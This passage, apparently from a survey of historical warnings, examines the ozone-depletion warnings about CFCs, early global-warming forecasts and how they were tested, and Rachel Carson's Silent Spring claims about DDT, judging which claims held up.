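The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, and the chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes. When the sun returns, even weak light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which react with ozone to form chlorine monoxide. There is so much chlorine monoxide that its molecules pair up. Sunlight then breaks the pairs apart and frees the chlorine again, so this cycle does not need single oxygen atoms. Molina, working with Luisa Molina, identified the pairing step in the laboratory in 1987. At some heights, nearly all the ozone disappears within weeks.

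Accounting for chlorine nitrate, which ties up chlorine, had lowered the 1976 estimate of ozone loss. Over Antarctica, the compound turned out to help cause the ozone hole.

### The flights and the treaty

Other explanations were still plausible in 1986. Some meteorologists thought a change in the winds was lifting ozone-poor air from below, and another theory was that nitrogen compounds formed during a peak in solar activity were destroying the ozone. Only the chlorine theory required large amounts of chlorine monoxide inside the vortex.

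In August and September 1987 a research version of the U-2 spy plane flew from southern Chile into the Antarctic vortex at about 18 kilometres, carrying an instrument built by James Anderson's group at Harvard. In late August chlorine monoxide rose to more than a hundred times its normal level as the plane entered the vortex, where much of the ozone was still intact. By mid-September the ozone in the same region had collapsed, and it fell along the flight path almost exactly where chlorine monoxide rose. Changing winds could not easily explain both the order of events and why ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose.

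Governments acted before this result. They signed a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared, so AI Impacts is wrong to list it as a result of the discovery. On 16 September 1987, the day of one of the most important flights, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators relied on models in which growing use of CFCs would thin the ozone layer worldwide. They had formally set the hole aside because its cause was in dispute, though they must have had it in mind.

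Du Pont had changed its position a year earlier, in September 1986, when it supported a worldwide limit and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Some European officials suspected that it wanted a treaty to create that market. It also faced possible American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors, and CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. These motives do not rule out that it had also changed its mind about the science.

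Du Pont still opposed a full phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-organised panel of more than 100 scientists reported that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole and that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969. Nine days later Du Pont announced that it would stop making CFCs. This more or less kept the promise it had made some 13 years earlier. Governments agreed in 1990 on a complete phase-out and in 1992 brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

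### Right cause, wrong magnitude

Molina and Rowland correctly identified the gases responsible and the role of chlorine, and satellites later confirmed the ozone loss they had expected near 40 kilometres. But the worst damage occurred over Antarctica at about half that height. It appeared after roughly a decade, though they had been thinking of the next century, and by the 1990s more than half of the ozone overhead was being destroyed there each October.

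How far the forecasts misjudged the size of the loss depends on the measure. The average loss over the globe peaked at only about 5 per cent in the early 1990s. That is a poor test of the forecasts, though it might make them seem accurate or even high, because they assumed that emissions would continue for many decades and governments cut them. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. That world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. Nobody can check this result directly, but the model includes the cloud reactions that earlier models left out.

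The committees' error ranges, such as 2 to 20 per cent, covered uncertainty about the speed of known reactions but not the possibility of a reaction that nobody had included. The range was narrowest in 1984, just as the ozone hole was opening. The missing chemistry could also have made the harm smaller than predicted, as chlorine nitrate first seemed to, so the case does not show that warnings usually understate the harm.

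### Recovery

Most of the CFCs released in the 1970s and 1980s are still in the air or have only recently left it. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment, the latest complete edition, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists an executive summary of the next edition, with the full report due at the end of 2026.

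Recovery may come later than these dates. The protocol exempts CFCs and related chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at typically 3.6 per cent of production, against 0.5 per cent in the reference scenario, and calculated that it could delay recovery over the mid-latitudes by about seven years. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that this leakage and space debris together could delay recovery by up to a decade, moving full recovery towards the 2070s.

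The evidence for recovery is strongest over Antarctica. According to NOAA's summary of the 2022 assessment, scientists had only low confidence in the limited signs of recovery elsewhere. The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery, because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex, and Newman estimates that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

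| Entry | CFCs and the ozone layer |
|---|---|
| Who warned | Molina and Rowland in 1974, with training in chemistry and university posts, new to stratospheric science, against a general assumption that CFCs were harmless |
| Who opposed | Du Pont and the other manufacturers. Scientists were divided over the size of the loss, and the National Academy accepted the mechanism from 1976 |
| Who stood to gain or lose | The manufacturers had sales at stake, though Du Pont could later gain from substitutes. The warners had their scientific reputations at stake |
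| Mechanism claimed | CFCs reach the stratosphere intact, ultraviolet light frees their chlorine, and each chlorine atom destroys many ozone molecules |
| Evidence at the time | Lovelock's measurements of CFCs in the air and laboratory data on the reactions, but no observed loss of ozone |
| Prediction | An eventual worldwide loss of about 7 to 13 per cent at constant production, over many decades |
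| Response | Spray-can bans in a few countries from 1978, the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and a phase-out in rich countries by 1996 |
| Outcome | Vindicated on the cause, wrong on the place, speed and size. The phase-out averted a much larger loss |

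## Early warnings of global warming

In 1938 Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather as a hobby, told the Royal Meteorological Society that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was already warming the Earth. Most meteorologists thought others had refuted this idea decades before.

In 1859 the British physicist John Tyndall found that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb infrared radiation, the form in which the ground gives off heat. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6 °C. He expected the doubling to take about 3,000 years at the rate people were then burning coal, and did not see the warming as a problem.

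In 1900 another Swede, Knut Ångström, reported an experiment that seemed to prove Arrhenius wrong. When his assistant removed a third of the carbon dioxide from a tube, almost no more infrared radiation passed through it. This suggested that the gas already blocked as much as it could, and water vapour seemed to absorb the same wavelengths. By 1929, as Fleming recounts in *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change*, the British meteorologist George Simpson described it as "now generally accepted" that changes in carbon dioxide had no appreciable effect on climate.

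The mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single slab, like the gas in the tube. Each layer of air absorbs radiation from below and emits some of its own, and heat escapes to space only from the thin upper layers. Extra carbon dioxide raises the height from which heat escapes. The air there is colder and radiates less, so the Earth loses less heat than it receives until it has warmed enough to restore the balance. Arrhenius had replied to Ångström along these lines, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood him, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026). Callendar faced a broad consensus that rested on very little research.

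### Callendar's calculation

According to a biographer cited in ASME's *The Engineer Who Discovered Global Warming*, Callendar began as a sceptic. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), he compared measurements of carbon dioxide from around 1900 with others from about 1935 and concluded that the level had risen. He estimated that people had added about 150 billion tons of the gas in half a century and that three-quarters of it was still in the air.

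He then calculated how much extra radiation the additional gas would send down to the ground. From this he estimated a warming of 0.003 °C a year, and about 2 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

Finally, he averaged the records of 147 weather stations by hand and found that the land had warmed by about 0.06 °C per decade. This was twice the rate he had calculated for carbon dioxide, so he attributed about half of the warming to it. Because cities are warmer than the countryside and were growing, he also compared urban and rural stations, and found no sign that cities had caused the trend. Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, compared his yearly averages with a modern record that used more than 2,000 stations by 1935, and found a correlation of 0.81.

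### Which objections were sound

Simpson called the match between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence", as Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist* reports, and implied that a non-expert was out of his depth. The meteorologists' main objections were of very different quality:

- **The old carbon dioxide measurements were unreliable.** This was a fair worry, since a nearby factory or even a flock of sheep could spoil a reading. But Callendar had chosen well. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, note that his values are very close to those scientists have since obtained from air trapped in ice.
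- **The oceans would absorb the extra gas.** This was wrong on the time scale that mattered. Callendar answered that the surface water would soon fill up and that the deep ocean would take thousands of years to turn over. He did overestimate the share that stays in the air, which is about half.
- **Water vapour already blocked the radiation.** Most scientists found this objection decisive, and it was wrong.
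- **Callendar had left out most of the weather.** This was sound. Rising air carries heat away from the ground, and he had counted only radiation. A warmer atmosphere also holds more water vapour, which adds to the warming, and may form more clouds, which could reduce it.
- **The warming might be natural.** This was largely right. Most of the rise up to 1940 probably had natural causes, and Archer and Pierrehumbert date the point at which human influence exceeded natural variation to the 1970s.

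Callendar was right about the cause but claimed to have detected its effect decades too early. His critics rightly doubted the detection, but many also rejected the mechanism for a bad reason.

Callendar wrote that burning fuel would probably benefit mankind, because crops would grow further north and "the return of the deadly glaciers should be delayed indefinitely". His paper named no harm, so by the definition used here it was a prediction, not a warning. According to the World Economic Forum's *The Callendar effect* (2022), he forecast a rise of 0.39 °C by the 21st century, about a third of what has occurred. He had assumed that emissions would stay constant, but they grew exponentially.

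### From a hobby to a report for the president

Between 1953 and 1959, the physicist Gilbert Plass used one of the new digital computers and better measurements of infrared absorption to redo the radiation calculation. He confirmed that water vapour did not mask the effect of carbon dioxide.

In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California used radioactive carbon to study how fast the sea takes up carbon dioxide. Revelle also realised that the chemistry of seawater limits how much more of the gas it can hold. The two men expected the amount in the air to rise by 20 to 40 per cent by the end of the century.

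Starting in 1957, their colleague Charles David Keeling set up stations to measure carbon dioxide in Antarctica and on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, far from the factories and forests that had distorted earlier readings. By 1965 his data showed an unmistakable rise.

In 1965 a panel of President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers wrote a 23-page appendix on carbon dioxide. According to *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008), the appendix warned that burning the remaining fossil fuels could triple the carbon dioxide in the air, and that by 2000 the change in climate could be "measurable and perhaps marked" and beyond any single country's control.

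Callendar was an outsider in training, post and opinion. Plass, Revelle and Suess had the relevant training and posts, so from the 1950s the idea of global warming had support inside science, though it was still a minority view. By the early 1960s, many scientists were seriously concerned (Weart, 1997). After the government's advisers wrote the 1965 report, nobody could fairly call global warming an outsider's claim, though many experts still doubted how large the effect would be.

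### The Charney range

Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, who worked at an American government laboratory, addressed the valid criticisms of Callendar's work. In 1967 they published a model of a single column of air that included convection as well as radiation, and in which warmer air held more water vapour. Doubling carbon dioxide warmed the column by about 2 °C. Callendar had reached the same figure without accounting for convection or the increase in water vapour, so the agreement was partly luck. In 1975 they published results from a three-dimensional model, in which warming was greatest at high latitudes.

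In July 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the evidence for the US National Research Council and concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Models from Manabe's group and from James Hansen's group at NASA had given results between 2 and 3.5 °C. The panel widened this range by half a degree at the lower end and by a full degree at the upper end, where it allowed more because it was unsure about high clouds, which trap heat.

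The Charney range lasted for decades, unlike the National Academy's estimates of ozone loss. In 2021 the UN's climate panel narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, which lies inside the 1979 range. The 1979 panel had left room for processes that its models handled badly, which the ozone committees had not done. Leaving room does not guarantee a good forecast, since nobody can know how much to leave for an unknown process.

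The chairman of the National Research Council's climate board wrote in the foreword to its 1979 report "Carbon Dioxide and Climate" that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Fossil-fuel companies later funded efforts to make the public doubt the science, much as the lead industry had done.

### Testing the forecasts

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tested climate models only on the years after each model was published. A match with earlier temperatures would have been weak evidence, because a model's builders may have adjusted it to fit them. They searched the literature for papers that projected both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide, and added the main projections from the UN climate panel's first three reports. They compared the resulting 17 projections, published between 1970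 and 2001, with observations up to 2017 or the end of the projection. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 were consistent. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

A forecast can miss because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming with the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the Earth's balance:

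implied warming for a doubling = 3.7 × (temperature change ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. If the temperature rose by 0.5 °C while the forcing rose by 1 watt per square metre, the implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide would be 1.85 °C. Implied warming is lower than the eventual warming described by the Charney range because the oceans take a long time to heat up. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

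Correcting for forcing matters most for the forecast Hansen presented to the US Senate in 1988. The scenario he called most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. But forcing in that scenario also grew 27 per cent faster than it did in reality, mainly because Hansen expected more methane, CFCs and related gases. Correcting for this difference reduces the overestimate to about 21 per cent, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

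The ratio of warming to forcing is a better test of whether Hansen understood the mechanism than the temperature projection the senators heard. Critics might call this an excuse, and they would have a point if the question were whether he had predicted future temperatures. Part of the gap between projected and observed warming came from a policy success, because the Montreal Protocol had cut CFCs.

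Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection on a scale where 1 meant perfect agreement and 0 meant no better than a forecast of no change. The average was 0.69. Some of the early projections were accurate partly by luck. Several 1970s models overestimated the atmosphere's response by assuming it would warm immediately, and underestimated the forcing by leaving out every gas except carbon dioxide, and these errors roughly cancelled. The study covers only average surface temperature, so it does not show whether forecasts of rainfall or storms were accurate. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author, works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model, though the team published its data and code.

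### The cooling that scientists supposedly predicted

Forecasting global warming in the 1970s was harder than it now looks, because the world had been cooling slightly. J. Murray Mitchell reported in 1963 that average temperatures had fallen since about 1940. Some scientists, especially Reid Bryson of the University of Wisconsin, blamed dust and smoke, which reflect sunlight. In 1971 S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in these particles might be enough to start an ice age.

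Critics of climate science often cite this period as proof that experts changed their views in response to recent weather. Peterson and colleagues searched journals from 1965 to 1979 for papers relevant to the climate of the coming decades or century.

| Papers that pointed to | Number | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neither, or undecided | 20 | 424 |
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |

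They classified the papers themselves, and many of the papers examined a single influence on climate without forecasting a temperature. Other readers might classify a few differently, but that could hardly turn 7 cooling papers and 44 warming papers into a consensus on cooling.

The myth that scientists in the 1970s agreed the Earth was cooling comes mostly from the press. *Newsweek* ran "The cooling world" in 1975, though in the same year the *New York Times* published one article suggesting that major cooling might be ahead and another reporting a warming trend. Selective quotation also contributed. In 2003 a former US energy secretary quoted a 1972 report as saying that the present warm period should be drawing to an end, but left out that the next ice age was some 20,000 years away and that human interference might already have changed the climate pattern.

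Bryson's concern had some basis, since particles from burning fuel probably did hold temperatures down until about 1975, when clean-air laws were reducing this pollution in rich countries. But he overestimated how much the particles would affect future temperatures compared with carbon dioxide. Rasool and Schneider's projection received the lowest score, 0.19, in Hausfather and colleagues' evaluation.

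### Forecasts of collapse

The successful forecasts were of the Earth's temperature. Predictions that society was about to collapse or that the ice was about to vanish have a much worse record, and the 1970s produced such predictions about both cooling and warming. Lowell Ponte's *The Cooling* (1976) predicted that falling temperatures could lead to billions of deaths by 2050. Bryson wrote in its preface that he could accept very few of the book's pages without questioning their accuracy or balance. *Hothouse Earth* (1975) described both polar ice caps melting.

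Forecasts of how warming would affect society depend on the physical forecasts and on further steps about harvests, prices, governments and migration that no model of the time could calculate. An error at any step can ruin the forecast. Scientists can overstate their forecasts too. In 2012 Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge specialist in sea ice, predicted that the Arctic Ocean would be ice-free in late summer by 2015 or 2016, but in September 2016 it still held more than 4 million square kilometres of ice.

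These failures don't count against Charney or Manabe, who had made no such claims. The success of the temperature forecasts also doesn't make a prediction of imminent collapse more credible, unless whoever makes it can defend the additional steps from warming to collapse. The harm from warming is real. In 2021 the UN's climate panel concluded that human influence had made heatwaves more frequent and more intense. How bad the harm will become depends largely on future emissions.

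| Entry | Global warming |
|---|---|
| Who warned | Callendar in 1938, without training in meteorology or a post, against the accepted view, though he predicted warming and welcomed it. Revelle and other presidential advisers in 1965 and Charney's panel in 1979, all insiders |
| Who opposed | Simpson and most meteorologists until the 1950s. Later, fossil-fuel companies and a minority of scientists |
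| Who stood to gain or lose | Callendar had little at stake. Fossil-fuel producers had their sales at stake, and climate researchers could gain funds and influence |
| Mechanism claimed | Carbon dioxide from burning fuel builds up in the air and reduces the heat that escapes to space |
| Evidence at the time | In 1938, patchy records and a crude calculation. In 1965, Keeling's measurements. In 1979, several models but no clear warming yet |
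| Prediction | Callendar: 0.03 °C per decade. The 1965 panel: "measurable and perhaps marked" change by 2000. Charney: 1.5 to 4.5 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide |
| Response | More research, a UN climate treaty in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, while global emissions kept growing |
| Outcome | Vindicated on the cause and roughly on the rate of warming. Forecasts of imminent collapse have failed where their dates have passed, and the rest are unresolved |

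## Silent Spring and DDT

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, published in September 1962, made several claims about pesticides, and some have held up much better than others. It is fairer to judge each claim on its own evidence, without averaging the results, than to let one settle the rest, as admirers do when they cite the return of the eagles and opponents do when they cite cancer or malaria. Listing the claims before looking at how they turned out makes it harder for readers to leave out the ones that don't fit their view of the book.

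*Silent Spring* made five main claims about DDT and similar chemicals: they build up through food chains, they kill birds and stop them from breeding, insects become resistant to them, they may cause cancer in people, and together they are poisoning nature as a whole.

A chemist first made DDT in 1874, but nobody discovered that it killed insects until 1939. Allied armies used it in the Second World War against the lice that carry typhus and the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The United States then used just over 600,000 tonnes domestically in 30 years, mostly on farms and forests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975).

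### Was Carson an outsider?

Carson had a master's degree in zoology and worked for the US government's fisheries and wildlife service for about 16 years, largely as a writer and editor. She resigned in 1952, when her book *The Sea Around Us* had sold well enough for her to live by writing. She had been worried about DDT since at least 1945, when she offered *Reader's Digest* an article on government tests of its effects on wildlife, but the magazine declined.

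Rachel Carson did no experiments for *Silent Spring*. She collected published studies, wrote to the researchers, asked specialists to read draft chapters, and listed her sources in about 50 pages at the back. This let her connect findings about fish, robins and mosquitoes that specialists had published separately, but it also made her depend on the experts she chose to trust.

Carson was an outsider by position, and Mazur coded her as a citizen source (see Resources). Her training made her an insider on wildlife, but not on toxicology or cancer. Her opinions made her an outsider to the Department of Agriculture and most farm scientists, who defended DDT, but not to the many wildlife biologists who shared her concern. Scientists had warned of DDT's hazards since the mid-1940s, and in 1957 the Forest Service banned spraying it in protective strips around water on its land.

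### Build-up through food chains

DDT barely dissolves in water but dissolves easily in fat, and it breaks down slowly. An animal that eats contaminated food uses up the food but keeps much of the DDT, which then passes to whatever eats the animal.

Carson's main example was Clear Lake in California, where officials had treated the water with DDD, a close relative of DDT, to kill gnats. The treated water contained about 0.02 parts per million of DDD, but plankton later contained about 5, plant-eating fish 40 to 300, and the fat of dead grebes, which eat fish, up to 1,600. She also described robins that died after towns sprayed their elms. Earthworms ate the fallen leaves and robins ate the worms. One researcher had calculated that 11 large worms could carry a lethal dose.

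Later research confirmed the build-up, though it also showed that fish and plankton absorb DDT directly from the water. By 1972 scientists had found DDT in whales far from where people had sprayed it. Even Edmund Sweeney, the hearing examiner who recommended that year that DDT stay on the market, found that it moves through food chains. Easter's *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (2020), a reposted blog essay hostile to DDT's modern defenders, quotes his finding.

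### Birds and their eggs

Carson had good evidence that spraying killed birds, but weaker evidence that DDT stopped survivors from breeding. In experiments, quail fed DDT laid eggs that often failed to hatch, and birdwatchers were counting very few young eagles. She could not explain how DDT might prevent breeding.

The explanation came from Derek Ratcliffe, a British biologist investigating the decline of the peregrine falcon. He had seen broken eggs in peregrine nests, according to Patuxent Research Notes' *DDE and birds of prey*, and wondered whether the shells had become thinner. Museums held eggs from earlier decades, but he could not break them to measure the shells. Birds Outside My Window, a birdwatching blog, gives the index he used instead:

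shell index = weight of shell (mg) ÷ (length × breadth, in mm)

Ratcliffe (1967), in *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey*, estimated the thickness of peregrine eggshells with an index, the shell's weight divided by its length times its breadth. The index had been steady for decades, then fell suddenly by about a fifth from 1947, soon after DDT came into general use. Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, reported that the shells of three declining American birds of prey had also thinned from 1947, by 19 per cent or more. They also found that herring gull eggs from five states had thinner shells where residues of DDT and related chemicals were higher.

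The museum eggs are strong evidence because their collectors could not have chosen them to make a point about DDT. But other things also changed after the war, so researchers tested the link directly. They fed captive kestrels DDE, which the body makes from DDT, and the more DDE the birds ate, the thinner their eggshells became. The relation between DDE in the egg and shell thickness was the same in wild kestrels. Thin shells break when a parent sits on them, and birds tend to destroy damaged eggs.

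At the 1972 hearing, the manufacturers objected that laboratory birds had been given exaggerated doses while under stress. Their chief witness against the eggshell evidence was a graduate student with limited training in statistics, while the other side called three professional ecologists and ornithologists. Congress then had EPA recheck its findings. The agency's report, *DDT* (1975), drew on nearly 500 new articles, none of which overturned a finding on wildlife. By then researchers had found that DDE blocks the enzyme that moves calcium into the shell. Shells were thickening again as residues fell, and ospreys off Long Island were raising 26 young a year, up from 4.

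DDT was not the only cause of the bird declines. In Britain the peregrine population crashed after 1955, mainly because adult birds were being killed by dieldrin, a more poisonous insecticide that Carson also attacked. Bald eagles recovered from fewer than 500 nesting pairs in the mainland United States in 1963 to nearly 10,000 in 2007, but people were also shooting fewer of them. Carson was wrong to link the robin's survival to the fate of the American elm, as the robin remained one of the most common birds in the country.

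### Insects that survive the spray

When farmers spray a field, a few insects may survive because they carry a gene that protects them. These insects breed, and after enough spraying most of the population carries the gene. Carson reported that the number of resistant species had risen from about a dozen before 1945 to 137 in 1960.

Entomologists already knew that insects were becoming resistant to pesticides when Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring*, so she was publicising a fact more than making a forecast. More than 500 insect and mite species are now resistant to at least one pesticide. American use of DDT peaked at about 36,000 tonnes in 1959, three years before her book, and fell to just over 5,000 tonnes by the early 1970s. The EPA lists resistance first among the causes of this decline, followed by better alternatives, public concern and government restrictions.

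### Cancer

Carson's evidence on cancer was much weaker. Government scientists had found liver tumours in rats that ate DDT, and Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, on whom she relied heavily, considered DDT a carcinogen. She also described individual cases, such as a woman who developed leukaemia after spraying her cellar for spiders. These cases cannot establish a cause, because some people who use sprays would develop leukaemia anyway. Carson had breast cancer while she wrote the book and kept it private, partly so that critics could not question her objectivity.

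By 1972 the animal evidence was stronger. The National Cancer Institute had tested 120 compounds on mice, and DDT was one of only 11 that clearly increased the number of tumours. This result countered the common objection that anything causes cancer at a high enough dose, but it did not show that the small amounts of DDT in food cause cancer in people.

The best human studies store blood from healthy people and wait to see who falls ill. In 1997 David Hunter and colleagues compared 240 American nurses who had developed breast cancer with others who had not, and found no more DDE in the blood of those with cancer. However, the blood was collected in 1989 and 1990, long after most of the exposure. In 2007 Barbara Cohn and colleagues studied blood that Californian women had given between 1959 and 1967, when DDT was still in use. Among women who had been under 14 in 1945, those with the most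 DDT in their blood had about five times the risk of breast cancer before the age of 50. This suggests that exposure in childhood may matter most, but the study included only 129 women with cancer and divided them by age.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer brought together 26 experts to review the evidence on DDT and cancer. They classed DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans", with sufficient evidence in animals and limited evidence in people (IARC, 2015). Some studies had linked it to liver cancer, testicular cancer and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Overall, the experts found no link between breast cancer and the amount of DDT in blood or fat.

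IARC classifies substances by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer, not by how many cancers they cause. Carson's claim that DDT can cause cancer in people may therefore be right, but her wider suggestion that pesticides were an important reason for the high rate of cancer has little support. If DDT greatly raised the risk of cancer in adults, the bigger studies would probably have found it.

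### A town without birds

*Silent Spring* opens with a fable about an American town where the birds have vanished, hens' eggs do not hatch and children suddenly die. Carson wrote that no such town existed, but each of these disasters had happened somewhere. The fable made the book famous, but nobody can test it as a forecast because she gave it no date, place or probability.

The spring without birdsong that Carson imagined has not come, even though total pesticide use on American farms more than tripled between 1960 and 1981. This does not show that she was wrong about DDT and its closest relatives, because most of the increase came from weedkillers, and the new chemicals generally broke down faster. Governments restricted the older chemicals, so nobody can observe what unlimited use would have done.

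Carson was right that pesticides had spread almost everywhere. IARC reports that DDT is still present in food and in human blood and fat. Carson did not demand a total ban, writing that "it is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used."

### The industry and the president's advisers

The chemical industry began attacking the book before it came out. In August 1962 Velsicol, which made two of the insecticides Carson criticised, urged her publisher to reconsider publishing it and suggested that "sinister influences" wanted to reduce the West's food supply. Monsanto published a parody in which insects overrun an America without pesticides. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist at American Cyanamid, said that following Carson would mean a return to the Dark Ages.

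Some of her critics had a better argument. Ira Baldwin, a University of Wisconsin bacteriologist who had led a National Academy of Sciences committee on pesticides and wildlife, complained that she had written a prosecutor's case. He was right that she wrote little about the crops and lives that pesticides had saved, but this lack of balance does not show that her facts were wrong.

President Kennedy asked his Science Advisory Committee to investigate. Its report, *Use of Pesticides*, came out on 15 May 1963, and Kennedy announced that he had already told the responsible agencies to carry out its recommendations. The Harvard Crimson reported that the panel, which included James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, fully acknowledged the benefits of pesticides but thought current practice was needlessly endangering public health. The committee wrote that "elimination of the use of persistent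 toxic pesticides should be the goal", a line the National Research Council quoted in its 1969 review. Between 1963 and 1969, four official committees recommended phasing out DDT.

### The ban of 1972

The government moved slowly until environmental groups went to court. In January 1971, under a court order, the EPA began to cancel the remaining uses of DDT. Thirty-one companies that sold DDT products demanded a hearing, which lasted seven months and included testimony from 125 expert witnesses. The Department of Agriculture took the companies' side.

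In April 1972 Sweeney recommended keeping every use that the department considered essential. He concluded that DDT was not a cancer hazard to people and that the disputed uses did not harm wildlife, although he also found that DDT could harm fish and useful animals. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, overruled him in June and cancelled nearly all uses on crops, effective at the end of the year.

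In *Consolidated DDT Hearings*, Ruckelshaus (1972) called the possibility that DDT caused cancer in people "remote and unquantifiable" at that time, and considered the risk to the environment much better established. He and Sweeney disagreed mainly about what to weigh the risks against. Sweeney compared them with everything DDT had done for farming and health. Ruckelshaus compared DDT with the available substitutes, so its benefit on cotton was only whatever it offered beyond theirs. That is the better comparison for a decision about future use, because farmers who stopped using DDT would still control insects by other means.

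The companies argued that Ruckelshaus should defer to Sweeney, who had watched the witnesses testify. Ruckelshaus replied that Sweeney had not claimed to base his findings on how honest the witnesses seemed. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), an appeals court rejected both the industry's challenge and one from the Environmental Defense Fund, which wanted a stricter ban. The court found only that substantial evidence supported the decision, not that the decision was the best one.

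DDT's main substitute, methyl parathion, breaks down quickly but is far more poisonous to the person spraying it. Four people had died when tobacco growers first used it. Ruckelshaus delayed the ban by six months so farm workers could be trained.

### Did the book cost millions of lives?

Critics such as Steven Milloy, an American commentator who campaigns against environmental regulation, blame restrictions on DDT for millions of deaths from malaria. DDT sprayed on the inside walls of houses can kill mosquitoes that rest there after biting, and one treatment lasts for months. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, had about 2.8 million cases of malaria in 1946 and only 17 in 1963. It stopped spraying in 1964, and by 1969 it had more than half a million cases a year.

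The charge against Carson holds only if her book led governments to withhold DDT from malaria programmes and DDT would have saved the people who died. The dates do not fit well. Ceylon stopped spraying, as the World Health Organization's strategy prescribed, because malaria had almost disappeared. It resumed when the disease returned, and changed to another insecticide in the 1970s when its mosquitoes became resistant to DDT. The organisation gave up its goal of worldwide eradication in 1969, three years before the American ban. Its programme had never covered most of tropical Africa, where malaria killed the most people. India went on spraying DDT and still had more than six million cases in 1976.

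The ban did not apply to malaria control. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) lists public health uses and exports among the exceptions, and Ruckelshaus wrote that his agency would not regulate the "felt necessities of other countries". In 1969, two-thirds of American DDT production was exported. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants that took effect in 2004, also allows the use of DDT to control insects that carry disease.

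Resistance to DDT also weakens the charge, because heavy crop spraying helps breed resistant mosquitoes. Carson warned in *Silent Spring* that resistance was undermining malaria control. Easter argues that by ending DDT's use on farms, Ruckelshaus and Carson "may well have saved millions of lives". But his estimate is no better supported than Milloy's, since nobody has measured how much the American ban slowed resistance abroad.

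The critics have a stronger case for the 1980s and 1990s, when some aid agencies were reluctant to pay for DDT even for indoor spraying. South Africa replaced DDT with another class of insecticides in 1996, partly for environmental reasons. Mosquitoes resistant to the new insecticides then arrived, and reported malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. South Africa returned to DDT and cases fell steeply, though it also introduced better drugs at about the same time. In 2006 the World Health Organization again publicly endorsed indoor spraying with DDT.

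It is well established that the 1972 ban exempted malaria control and that the eradication campaign failed for other reasons. There is still dispute about how many people died because donors later avoided DDT, and about how much of that reluctance came from *Silent Spring*.

| Entry | Silent Spring and DDT |
|---|---|
| Who warned | Carson in 1962, with training in zoology but no post since 1952, against the prevailing view in agriculture but with support from wildlife biologists |
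| Who opposed | Pesticide manufacturers, the Department of Agriculture and many farm scientists |
| Who stood to gain or lose | Manufacturers had sales at stake, and farmers a cheap insecticide. Carson had her reputation and the income from her book |
| Mechanism claimed | Long-lasting chemicals collect in fat, pass up food chains, and poison animals and perhaps people, while insects evolve resistance |
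| Evidence at the time | Strong on food chains, bird deaths and resistance. Indirect on breeding failure, and weak on human cancer |
| Prediction | More resistance, fewer birds and more cancer, with no overall dates or numbers |
| Response | Science advisers' report in 1963, US ban on nearly all crop uses from the end of 1972, with exemptions for public health |
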